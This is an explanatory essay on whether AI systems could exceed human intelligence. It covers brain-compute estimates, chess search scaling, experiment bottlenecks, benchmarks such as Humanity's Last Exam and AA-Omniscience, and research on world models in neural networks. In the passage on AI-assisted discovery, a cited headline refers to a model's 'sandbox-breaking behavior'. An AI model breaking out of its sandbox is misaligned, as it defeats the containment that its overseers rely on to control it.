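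A larger memory lets a system take more into account at once, but it may also make the system less likely to learn abstractions. Genewein and colleagues describe the computer scientist Neil Lawrence's argument that people communicate very slowly compared with how much their brains process, so they have to compress what they know into abstract models. A machine that can exchange everything in full detail may never need such models, and so may never learn to form them. Training on human writing passes on many of our abstractions, but nobody knows whether that is enough.

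### The brain's computing power

Electronic components are about ten million times faster than neurons, according to *Superintelligence 5*, but a brain has a great many neurons working at once. To compare totals, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) measures computation in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where an operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and considered four ways of estimating how many FLOP/s would match the brain.

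Carlsmith described four ways to estimate how much computation it would take to match the human brain. The first estimates the arithmetic needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what people can do. The second starts with the computation machines use to imitate one part of the brain, such as the retina, and scales it up to the whole brain. The third uses the brain's energy supply to set an upper bound. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, and the brain's 20 watts or so is enough for at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second. The fourth, which he discussed only briefly, starts from how much information moves around the brain.

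Carlsmith found it plausible that matching the human brain takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ is necessary below 10%. The plausible range is too wide to settle who is smarter. A computer that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would have 100 times the necessary power if 10¹³ is right, but only a hundredth of it if 10¹⁷ is right.

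A precise figure would not settle the question either, because Carlsmith estimated how much computation would be enough to match the human brain "given the right software". In 2020 the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could already perform about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, 400 times his best guess, but nobody had a program that made it think as well as a person. The nematode worm *C. elegans* is a smaller example. It has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Computing power is hardly the obstacle to simulating so few neurons, yet when Carlsmith wrote, no simulated worm behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations.

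FLOP/s also don't measure memory or the speed at which data can move, which often limit a system more than arithmetic does. They don't cover training either. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ operations to label a picture but took about 10¹⁹, a billion times more, to train. A computer large enough to run a system as capable as a person might therefore be far too small to train one.

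What a given amount of computation achieves depends on how it is organised. If a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations per second, it has far more computing power than a pocket calculator, but most people cannot multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads.

### Chess, where the gains are measurable

A chess program looks ahead by considering its own moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those, and so on. A typical position offers about 35 legal moves, so a program that considers every possibility must examine about 35 times as many positions to look one move further, counting each player's turn as a move. With N times as much computation, it can look log N / log 35 moves further. That is about 1.9 moves for N = 1,000 and 3.9 for N = 1,000,000.

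No strong chess program uses brute-force search. Genewein and colleagues observe that adding computation to such a search fails in nearly every realistic domain, including chess, and that the breakthroughs have come from searching more efficiently. Most classical chess programs use alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines of play that a sensible opponent would never allow. In the best case, it cuts the effective number of choices per position from 35 to about 6, the square root of 35, so 1,000 times more computation lets the program look 3.9 moves further ahead instead of 1.9.

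Better software has greatly reduced the computation needed to play chess at the top human level. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining 200 million positions per second, or about 36 billion in three minutes, the average time for a move. A hobbyist's experiment, *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, found that the modern program Stockfish needed fewer than 100,000 positions per move to match a top human player, about 360,000 times fewer than Deep Blue examined. The ratio is rough, partly because the tester inferred the human level from games against an older program. The tester also gives Deep Blue's 200 million positions as a figure per move, not per second, which would make the ratio 2,000.

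In a match DeepMind reported in 2018, its program AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, examined about 60,000 positions per second, while Stockfish examined about 60 million. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games and lost 6. AlphaZero may still have used as much computation as Stockfish, or more, because it evaluated each position with a large neural network, which takes far more arithmetic than Stockfish then used for each position.

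The best way to see what computation adds is to give one program different amounts of it. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a small AlphaZero-style program and matched it against Stockfish 13 at several search budgets. With no search, playing the move its network preferred, the program had an Elo rating of 1,658. Its rating rose to 2,456 with 100 searches per move, 2,925 with 1,000, 3,114 with 10,000 and 3,251 with 100,000, which takes under five seconds. The chess site rebel13.nl ran a similar test in which programs played themselves at different speeds. A 100-point Elo advantage means scoring about 64% against an opponent, and a 41-point advantage means about 56%.

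| Measurement | Elo points gained per doubling of computation |
|---|---|
| Thompson and colleagues, programs from 1957 to 2019 | 73 |
| Deep Blue team's planning estimate | 60 |
| Braun, 100 to 1,000 searches per move | 141 |
| Braun, 1,000 to 10,000 searches | 57 |
| Braun, 10,000 to 100,000 searches | 41 |
| rebel13.nl, Komodo Dragon 2.5, 1 to 16 seconds | 34 to 55 |
| rebel13.nl, Stockfish 14, 1 to 16 seconds | 15 to 37 |

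Thompson and colleagues attribute 88% of the variation in chess programs' playing strength since 1957 to computing power, which is probably too high. Hardware and software improved together over those six decades, so a comparison across programs attributes to hardware some of the gains that came from better software. The same paper cites a study estimating that a modern program could have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 computer, which had a tiny fraction of Deep Blue's computing power.

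Braun's figures avoid this problem because the network stayed the same. Each rating is uncertain by about 50 points, so the fall from 141 points per doubling to 57 is clear, but the further fall to 41 could be noise. The gains probably shrink because there is less room left to improve at chess. Draws rose from 24 of 100 games in Braun's closest match without search to 56 of 100 in the closest match at 100,000 searches. If perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, as most experts believe, extra computation adds less as both players approach perfect play.

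Computation used in training also has a lasting effect. Braun's network can play without search because it learned from about 100 billion simulated lines of play across 3.25 million games. Each search found slightly better moves than the network first preferred, and training taught the network to prefer those moves without searching. A DeepMind model with 270 million parameters went much further, reaching a rating of 2,895 in fast games on the website Lichess without any search, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), though website ratings are not directly comparable with official ones.

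People store the results of practice in a similar way. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* reviews research on experts such as firefighters, who usually recognise the right action without comparing options. Novices compare options carefully but often choose badly because they do not know which facts matter. Giving them ten times as long to think would not supply that knowledge.

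Go, weather forecasting and protein shape prediction all need exponentially more computation to improve at a steady rate, as chess does. Thompson and colleagues found that ten times more computing power was associated with 246 more Elo points in Go, three-day weather forecasts that were a third of a degree more accurate, and 6.7 more points on a 100-point score for predicting protein shapes.

### Waiting for experiments

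Suppose a research project takes five years, and for one of those years the researchers can only wait for experiments to finish. A machine that thinks ten times faster does the other four years of work in 0.4 years, so the project takes 1.4 years and runs about 3.6 times faster. At a thousand times human speed, it takes just over a year. The year of waiting remains however fast the machine thinks, so the project can never run more than five times faster. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. If a share w of the original time is unavoidable waiting, the greatest possible speed-up is 1/w.

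The limit applies to AI research as well. Genewein and colleagues point out that purely digital researchers would still have to run ever larger experiments and wait for the results. Thinking faster would not shorten that wait, but better hypotheses could reduce the number of experiments, and accurate simulations could replace some of them. A laboratory can also run several experiments at once if none depends on the result of another.

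### Three hundred attempts

A system can also use more computation to attempt a problem many times. Suppose it solves a hard problem on one attempt in 100, and anyone can check whether a solution is right. The chance that an attempt fails is 0.99, so the chance that 300 independent attempts all fail is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Using 300 times the computation therefore raises the chance of finding a solution from 1% to about 95%. This method suits mathematics and programming because solutions are often easy to check. The proof-checking language Lean, for example, accepts a proof only if every step is valid.

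The method fails without a way to check answers. Three hundred attempts yield about three right answers, and choosing one attempt at random brings the success rate back to 1%. On its visual puzzles, OpenAI's o3 chose the most common answer, which works when wrong answers are scattered. But if the same wrong answer turns up in 5% of attempts, it appears about 15 times, against three for the right answer, and more attempts make it more likely to be chosen.

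If a system is right about once in 100 tries, and the check on its answers wrongly accepts one bad answer in 100, only about half of the accepted answers are right. A system that usually fails therefore needs a check far more reliable than itself. Genewein and colleagues count the lack of good tests for superhuman work among the main things that could stall AI progress.

The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, but copies of one model share the same training, so they probably share many of the same gaps. Suppose the 1% success rate is an average, and the system can never solve half of the problems but solves the other half on 2% of attempts. With 300 attempts per problem, it would solve almost every problem in the solvable half and none in the other, for an overall success rate of about 50%, not 95%. If the system always solves one problem in 100 and never solves the rest,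 it solves no more problems with 300 attempts than with one.

### Is a fast calculator intelligent?

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025, revised May 2026), the economists Dominitz and Manski argue against defining intelligence by computation. They start from decision theory, which studies how to choose an action without knowing which of several possible states the world is in. The chooser first discards any action that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Then a rule selects among the remaining actions, for example by the highest average payoff. Both steps take calculation, so one could define intelligence as the capacity to carry them out.

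Dominitz and Manski reject that definition, citing the economist Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1955 that people's limited "computational and predictive ability" lets them only roughly approximate ideal rationality. Simon and his successors called this bounded rationality, not a lack of intelligence. People have long made up for these limits with devices such as abacuses and slide rules. Dominitz and Manski consider a calculator "just a device used by humans", even though it does sums faster and more accurately than its owner. They reserve the word "intelligence" for the ability to form a realistic view of which states of the world are possible.

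A large FLOP/s figure does not make a machine smart, as the supercomputer Fugaku shows. But the analogy with a calculator is weaker for a system that carries out the whole task. A calculator speeds up only a small part of a person's thinking, because the person still has to choose the sum and interpret the answer. A system that chooses its own sums and acts on the results isn't limited by a person's speed.

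Dominitz and Manski also leave more room for computation than their conclusion suggests. They would consider a chooser less intelligent for ignoring options it could have evaluated without extra time or effort. Which options those are depends on computing power, so a chooser that can evaluate more options can make better decisions than another with the same view of the world. Whether to call the better chooser "more intelligent" or only less bounded is largely a question of words, and it does not affect who gets better results.

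Bostrom's speed and collective superintelligences are the main reply to the calculator argument, because neither has to think better than people do. If 20,000 copies of an expert-level system each thought ten times faster than a person, they would take one year to do the 200,000 years of expert work in DeepMind's bar for superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of fast human-level systems would amount to superintelligence.

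Running so many copies could become affordable if current trends continue. Each year, hardware gives about 1.5 times more computation per dollar, spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computation a task needs by a factor of about three. Multiplied together and rounded down, these give tenfold growth in effective computation per year. Another decade at this rate would bring a factor of ten billion, enough to turn each copy running today into more copies than there are people on Earth. The trend may not last ten years, and larger models could use up much of the gain, but even a shorter period of growth could matter. Keeping up the pace of progress in computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Increasing a workforce of artificial researchers 18-fold would take hours if their owner diverted existing computers, or weeks if it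 had to install new ones.

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, imagined millions of copies of an AI, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner and 10 to 100 times faster than a person. Among the factors that would still limit them, he listed the slowness of the outside world, missing data and human institutions. He expected progress in biology to speed up about tenfold, with 50 to 100 years of discoveries arriving in five to ten. If a tenth of the time in biology were unavoidable waiting, Amdahl's law would cap the speedup at tenfold.

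The reply is convincing for work that splits into parts and yields results people can check, such as writing software or proving theorems. It is less convincing when every copy lacks the same idea. Genewein and colleagues think it highly improbable that a current model trained only on pre-Newtonian science could reason its way to general relativity. If so, a million copies might also fail, though experiments and long exchanges among them could change that.

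### Physical and complexity limits

A signal at the speed of light takes about 0.07 seconds to reach the other side of the Earth. That would seem like more than a minute to a mind that thinks a thousand times faster than a person, so the distant parts of a fast mind spread around the world could not communicate quickly by its own standards. Bostrom suggested that a very fast mind might cope with the slowness of its surroundings by being very small. Physics also limits how fast a given mass can compute and how much information fits into a given space with a given amount of energy.

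None of these limits is near the human level. Carlsmith's best guess for the brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Even if each operation erased a thousand bits, which is a generous allowance, Landauer's principle would let a machine running on the brain's 20 watts do several thousand times as much computation.

Extra computation helps little with some problems, for mathematical reasons. Suppose a planner checks every combination of projects on a list to find the best one. Each additional project doubles the number of combinations, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more projects, and one a million times faster about twenty more. Computer scientists have long assumed that, for certain problems, the time any exact method needs grows exponentially with the size of the problem. In 2026 AI systems produced candidate refutations of one standard form of that assumption, the Exponential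 Time Hypothesis, so the limits may be less strict than they seemed. In practice, a planner rarely needs the perfect answer, and approximate methods often find a very good one quickly. Chess programs became superhuman by using approximate methods, without solving chess.

Other limits remain even with better algorithms. No program can tell, for every possible program, whether that program will ever finish running. Nobody can simulate weather, living organisms or economies precisely enough to avoid waiting to see what happens. Missing information is another obstacle. Dominitz and Manski stress that collecting more data in the same way does not reveal what the people who never answered a survey would have said.

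Sotala notes that predicting further ahead often takes exponentially more measurements, but adds that people are not necessarily close to the limit of what can be predicted. Genewein and colleagues also caution that the known limits rarely show whether a particular feat, such as curing ageing or simulating a whole human brain, is possible.

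## Does knowing more than any person count?

A novice firefighter given ten times as long to think would still lack an expert's knowledge, so we have to count knowledge separately from computation. A language model trained on a large part of the internet has processed far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Whether that makes it smarter depends on what "knowing" means.

Suppose a patient's fingers turn white and numb in the cold. To help, a doctor must have learned about Raynaud's syndrome, a condition in which the small blood vessels of the fingers narrow too readily. The doctor must also recall it from the patient's description, since the patient won't name the condition. A good doctor notices when the symptoms fit nothing familiar and refers the patient to someone else. Occasionally, a doctor sees that a finding from another branch of medicine suggests a treatment nobody has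 tried. These tasks require storing facts, retrieving them when relevant, recognising the limits of one's knowledge, and combining facts into something new.

A library only stores facts. It may hold more about Raynaud's syndrome than any doctor has read, but a reader must already suspect where to look and must judge whether a passage applies to the patient. A search engine finds the passage sooner, but someone still has to choose the search terms. Nobody calls a library smart, because the reader does the searching and judging.

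Results on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four answer options each, show that access to facts can be of little help. According to *AI Model Evaluations*, a guide from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, experts with PhDs answer 65% correctly. Skilled people from outside the field get 34%, even when they can search the web, and random guessing would get 25%.

### Humanity's Last Exam

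By the end of 2024 the best language models scored above 90% on popular knowledge tests, so those tests could no longer distinguish between them. In January 2025 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a training data supplier, launched a much harder test. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes its 2,500 questions from dozens of fields. They range from translating ancient Palmyrene inscriptions to identifying tiny structures in bird anatomy, according to SciTechDaily's *Don't Panic Yet* (2026). Alexandr Wang, who later announced from Meta that superintelligence "is arriving", is a co-author of the paper.

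Specialists wrote the questions, each with one clear answer that is easy to check but hard to find with a quick search. The organisers then tested every question on leading AI models and rejected those the models got right. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports that more than 70,000 attempted submissions produced about 13,000 questions that the models got wrong, and that expert reviewers cut these to 2,500.

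At launch, the best model, OpenAI's o1, scored about 8%. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 48.4% by February 2026. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, which could use tools while answering.

The exam exaggerated how little the models of 2024 knew, because a question was included only if those models failed it, while its author, a specialist, knew the answer. An exam of questions that a model could answer and specialists could not would have put people far behind. The rise in scores since then is better evidence, because later models played no part in choosing the questions. Some of the rise could still come from models having seen the public questions during training, so the organisers keep a private set to detect this.

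Search tools probably account for less of the 74.2% than one might expect. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)*, the organisers looked for questions that a model answered correctly with web search but wrongly without it, checked each by hand, and removed those whose answers were easy to find.

The exam's makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested models on it without tools, so the results are not comparable with Fable 5.2's. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 68%, scoring 78% on reasoning and 58% on knowledge. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra matched it on reasoning but scored only 50% on knowledge. Both models did better on reasoning, the reverse of what one would expect if language models stored facts but could not reason. The gap does not prove that models reason better than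 they remember, because the two halves may not be equally hard and the knowledge questions cover obscure facts.

Human experts score around 90% in their own domains, according to Live Science, but no one is an expert in all of the exam's more than 100 subjects. Suppose, for simplicity, that there are exactly 100 subjects with equal numbers of questions, and that an unusually broad scholar scores 90% in three of them and 5% in the rest. The scholar's total is 0.03 × 90 + 0.97 × 5, or about 7.5%, slightly below o1's score at launch.

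By that estimate, Fable 5.2 scores about ten times as high as any individual could. A panel with a specialist for every subject would score higher, at about 90% to the model's 74%. On this exam, the model passes Good's test, which compares it with the cleverest individual, but fails DeepMind's, which compares it with a large group of experts.

### Wrong answers and no answers

On Humanity's Last Exam, wrong answers and blanks both score zero, so a model that is only 2% sure of an answer does best to give it anyway. But in medicine or law, giving a false answer can do much more harm than admitting ignorance.

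Phan and colleagues also measured calibration error, the gap between the confidence a model states and how often it is right. A model that states 80% confidence and is right 8% of the time is off by 72 percentage points. Most models had calibration errors above 70%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) warns against reading this as a rate of false answers, or "hallucinations", because a model that answers every question wrongly with 0% confidence has no calibration error. A model that is always right but states 0% confidence has the largest possible error.

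A more direct test is AA-Omniscience, which has 3,000 questions about business, law, health, the humanities, science and software. A correct answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and declining to answer scores zero. If a model is right with probability p, answering earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, so it should answer only when p is above one half.

In autumn 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the most correct answers of any model on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score. The published figures are enough to estimate how many wrong answers each gave.

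| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers per 100 questions | 68 | 59 |
| Wrong answers per 100 questions | 22 | 5 |
| Net score | 46 | 54 |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions not answered correctly | 69% | 11% |

Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, but when it did not have the right answer, it usually gave a false one. About 24% of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with about 7% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Fable 5.1 is the better model only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a correct one does good.

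The last row of the table shows what Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate. The lowest rate in November 2025 was 28%, for Claude 4.5 Haiku (Artificial Analysis, 2025). A year later it was 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon. The company replaced some questions during that year, but this lowered the average model's net score by only two points, so it probably explains little of the improvement.

A model can have a low rate without knowing much, since one that declined every question would score a perfect 0%. Gemini 4 Argon was not among the three models with the highest net scores, which implies that it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. The leaderboard has no human entrants, so it cannot show whether people are better than machines at recognising the limits of their knowledge. The results show, however, that models still differ greatly in this ability, and that the model that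 knows the most is not the one whose answers are safest to trust.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, described what he called "undiscovered public knowledge". Some medical papers reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome tend to have thicker blood, platelets that clump easily, and vessels that narrow too readily. Others reported that fish oil thins blood, reduces clumping and relaxes vessels. Both sets of findings were public, but the two groups of researchers hardly ever cited each other. Swanson combined the findings and proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome.

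The papers could not show whether he was right. A small double-blind trial published in 1989 found that fish oil let patients with the primary form of the condition, which has no underlying disease, withstand cold for longer. Patients whose symptoms came from another disease did not benefit.

Breadth helps with this kind of discovery because the number of possible links grows much faster than the number of fields. A thousand specialities form 499,500 pairs. A scientist who follows two specialities can look for links in one pair, and one who manages to follow five can cover ten pairs. A language model has read something from all thousand specialities. But most shared features don't indicate a real link. Inflammation, for instance, would link many diseases to many drugs. Someone must still find out which links are real, usually by experiment.

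Two AI results from 2025 resemble Swanson's. In February Google described its "AI co-scientist", a group of AI agents that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, asked it how certain stretches of DNA come to appear in many species of bacteria, a question his team had already answered but not yet published. The DNA spreads by building a virus-like shell, but the shell has no tail of its own, which it needs to attach to a new host. After two days, the system's top-ranked suggestion matched what the team's experiments had shown, that the DNA borrows tails from a range of different viruses, which lets it enter different species.

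The team had not published the answer, so the system cannot simply have retrieved it. But the last step was short, because Penadés's group had reported in 2023 that these stretches of DNA spread by taking tails from viruses. The system only had to connect that finding with the fact that different tails fit different hosts.

The second result came in May 2025 from FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco. Its system, Robin, searched the literature on dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss in old age. In a healthy eye, a layer of cells behind the retina clears away debris from the light-sensing cells. Robin proposed treating the disease by strengthening this process, and suggested drugs to test. FutureHouse's researchers tested them on cultured cells, and Robin analysed the results and proposed a second round of tests. In that round, ripasudil, a drug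 already used in Japan for glaucoma, increased the cells' clearing activity.

The cell experiments confirmed that the drug has the predicted effect, but they could not show that it saves anyone's sight. Other scientists had already linked the enzyme that ripasudil blocks to macular degeneration, so the idea was not entirely new. The Google and FutureHouse results are good evidence that AI can find plausible links between published findings and that some of these links hold up in experiments. They don't provide a success rate, which would require counting the failed suggestions too.

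AI can also add to human knowledge without linking separate fields. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a calculation about black holes in very small theoretical universes, which physicists began in 2003 and left unfinished because it was too laborious. Fable 5.2 completed it, largely on its own, and found that black holes form abruptly in these universes as they heat up, just as they do in large ones. The physicists already knew which calculation to do but lacked the labour to finish it. AI's recent proofs in mathematics may also owe as much to long chains of reasoning as to breadth of knowledge.

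### Specialisation and judgement

People specialise because learning takes years, so the facts needed to solve a problem are often spread across several people. Specialists can pool what they know, but first they have to find each other and learn enough of each other's vocabulary to talk. A single model with knowledge of many subjects avoids much of this work. This gives it an advantage over every individual, and over many teams, even if it knows less about each subject than the best specialist.

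Broad knowledge is much weaker evidence of good judgement. Hospital staff who read Swanson's paper in 1986 would have had to decide whether to give money and patients to a trial of fish oil or to some other trial. The answer had not been published anywhere, and experts would have disagreed about it. Wide reading would have helped, for instance by showing how often similar ideas had failed, but someone would still have had to weigh those failures against the possible benefit.

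Humanity's Last Exam cannot test such decisions because it accepts only questions with known answers. Scale AI says a high score would show expert-level performance on closed questions but "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities". One question asks for Jason's maternal great-grandfather in Greek mythology. Ancient writers disagree even about who Jason's mother was, so the answer key has to follow one tradition. A model earns the point by giving the name in the key, without having to decide which ancient writer a historian should rely on or explain why.

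## What is a better model of the world, and how can it be tested?

Exams test a system's knowledge of settled questions, and forecasting contests test its predictions of what will happen. People making decisions also need to know what would happen if they acted differently, which a world model is meant to predict.

Researchers often use the term more loosely. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that people apply it to video generators, learned simulators and much else. Zhu separates passive models, which learn patterns from observation, from action-conditioned models, which predict how the surroundings respond to an action. A passive model can be extremely accurate without helping anyone choose between actions.

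### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force

In the 17th century the astronomer Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus. His rule predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, but it gave no reason for the ellipses. Isaac Newton later supplied the reason. The sun and a planet attract each other with a force

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Together with Newton's laws of motion, this formula yields Kepler's ellipses, and it also covers falling apples and spacecraft.

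Suppose the Earth's orbit is a circle and a giant rocket could raise the Earth's speed by 10%. An ellipse fitted to the Earth's past positions predicts that the Earth will stay on its old path. Newton's laws predict a new path that swings out to about 1.5 times the present distance from the sun, and a year of about 17 months. They also predict that the Earth would leave the solar system if its speed rose by 42%.

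The ellipse and the force law predict the same positions until someone fires the rocket, so no record of those positions, however long, can show which one a forecaster is using. To find out, a tester has to change something or set a new kind of problem.

### A network that predicts orbits almost perfectly

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a neural network trained only to predict orbits, as Kepler's laws do, would also learn Newton's laws. They used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and recorded the coordinates of the stars and planets at regular intervals. Then they trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next coordinates from the earlier ones. On solar systems it had never seen, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1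 means they match the true values perfectly.

The team then applied what it calls an inductive bias probe. Anyone who learns from a handful of examples has to guess about all other cases, and the guesses depend on which cases the learner treats as alike. A physicist treats two orbits as alike when their masses, relative positions and relative velocities match, because these quantities (the state, in the language of the paper) determine everything that follows. The probe checks whether the network does the same:

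1. Create 100 small data sets of 100 examples each. In each set, every example carries a number that is a simple function of the orbit's state.
2. Retrain a separate copy of the network on each set.
3. Have all 100 copies predict the number for orbits they have not seen.
4. Check whether orbits in similar states get similar predictions from the copies, and compare the result with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state directly.

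The network did badly. It often gave similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

Vafa and colleagues tested the network more directly by retraining it on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then retrained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated solar systems and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. In one sample, the best formula made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not depend on distance. Four other samples produced four other formulas, none of which was Newton's. The oracle led to the correct law in every sample, so neither the task nor the search for formulas explains the network's failure.

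Othello gave a similar result. Networks trained on 20 million games nearly always predicted a legal next move. But when the team retrained one network to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, and the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. The original training had rewarded only predicting moves, and the network had recovered just enough of the board to do that.

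The probe can only test for a world model that the researchers specify in advance, so a network that fails might still have a different coherent model. This is unlikely for the orbits, because the network produced five incompatible force laws. Near-perfect prediction therefore doesn't guarantee a world model.

### What *From Kepler to Newton* changed

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, February 2026), a follow-up from Stanford, traced much of the failure to the network's design, beginning with how it represented space. Vafa's team had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and let the network learn a separate code for each bin, starting from random numbers. Neighbouring bins were therefore as unrelated as distant ones when training began. Even after 20 billion tokens of training data, the network's map of space was blurred, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. Gravity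 depends on distance, which a network with a blurred map cannot measure well.

Liu and colleagues fed the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead. But each small error now distorted the next prediction, and the simulated planets crashed into the sun or flew off to infinity. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to recover from its own errors. With the right amount of noise, it beat the best version with bins at every amount of training data.

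When the network could see 100 past positions, it still worked like Kepler rather than Newton, fitting an ellipse to the positions and continuing the curve. In Newton's mechanics, the present position and the one just before it are enough to determine the next, provided the interval is short. So the researchers restricted the network to two positions and tested how well a simple readout of its internal activity could recover the force and the shape of the ellipse, again measured by R².

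| Quantity recovered from the network | Network sees 2 positions | Network sees 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitational force | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Shape of the ellipse | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network that used more points also made more accurate predictions, because an ellipse fitted to 100 points is less sensitive to noise than a force computed from two. Scoring the networks only on accuracy would therefore have favored Kepler's model over Newton's.

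The value of the Newtonian network remains uncertain. Liu and colleagues speculate that a model based on forces would cope better with situations unlike its training data. They also simplified the problem by giving every star in their data the same mass. Two positions are enough to calculate a planet's speed but not how strongly its star attracts it, so the two-position network would probably fail if the stars differed in mass, as they did in the original experiment. A readout also shows only that the force can be calculated from the network's activity, and the researchers had to know what to look for. They also supplied the hint that only the recent past matters, which is part of what Newton had to discover.

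### Agents that pursue long goals

The orbit network only observes, and its training did not reward it for predicting what an action would do. By contrast, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent competent at long enough sequences of goals must have learned a model of its environment, whatever its design or training.

The theorem concerns an environment with a finite number of states. Each action, taken in a given state, leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability P. A world model here is a set of estimates of these probabilities. The goals are sequences such as "reach the workshop, then pick up the tool, then open the door", and a goal's depth is its number of steps. The agent's failure rate, δ, is measured relative to the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would achieve some goal 80% of the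 time, this agent must achieve it at least 72% of the time. The same limit on failure applies to every goal up to depth n.

In the proof, a tester offers the agent bets. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door with an unknown probability. The agent's goal is either to step left first and have the door open at most six times in ten pulls, or to step right first and have it open more than six times. A good agent chooses the more likely option. The tester then repeats the offer with other thresholds.

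If the true probability is 0.7, a perfect agent steps right when the threshold is six, since more than six openings have a 65% chance. When the threshold is seven it steps left, since at most seven openings have a 62% chance. The switch at seven out of ten gives an estimate of 0.7, and more pulls would give a finer one. The tester never looks inside the agent, so the information must be present in its choices. The theorem puts a limit on the error of the estimate:

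error ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an event with P = 0.5 and an agent with a failure rate of 0.1, the formula gives these limits:

| Depth of goals the agent can handle (n) | Largest possible error |
|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 |
| 101 | 0.07 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 |

An agent that handles goals of depth 11 might therefore estimate that a fair coin lands heads only 26% of the time. At depth 1,001, its estimate must lie between about 48% and 52%. Depth matters more than reliability, since even an agent that succeeds at goals of depth 1,001 only a tenth as often as the best possible agent must have a model accurate to within 0.07.

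The guarantee is weak for rare events. If an event has probability P = 0.001, then with a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 1,001, the error can reach 0.0015, which is more than the probability itself. An agent could therefore be highly competent at long tasks and still treat a one-in-a-thousand accident as impossible.

Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent whose goals depend only on its next action can be perfect while its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. To open a door at the first attempt, for example, it only has to know whether the lever or the button is more likely to work. The right choice is the same whether their chances are 90% and 50% or 2% and 1%. This argument therefore gives no reason to infer a world model from skill at one-step tasks.

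The theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment, that the rules never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The last condition excludes irreversible mistakes, which are common in real life. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The researchers could still recover an accurate model on average, and its error shrank as the goals got longer, roughly as the formula predicts. The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain a model, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

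*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, if their failure rate is below one half. The argument no longer works at one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between left and right would succeed at least half as often as the best agent while knowing nothing about the lever.

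Cifuentes also found simpler bets that work for agents that do not randomise. Suppose a perfect agent would rather bet that the door will open on the first pull than that it will stay shut three times in a row, but would rather bet that it will stay shut twice in a row than that it will open on the first pull. These two choices show that the probability of the door opening on a pull is between 0.32 and 0.38. With bets of this kind, the error shrinks in proportion to log n / n instead of 1/√n. At n = 1,000, leaving out constants, that is about 0.007 instead of 0.03.

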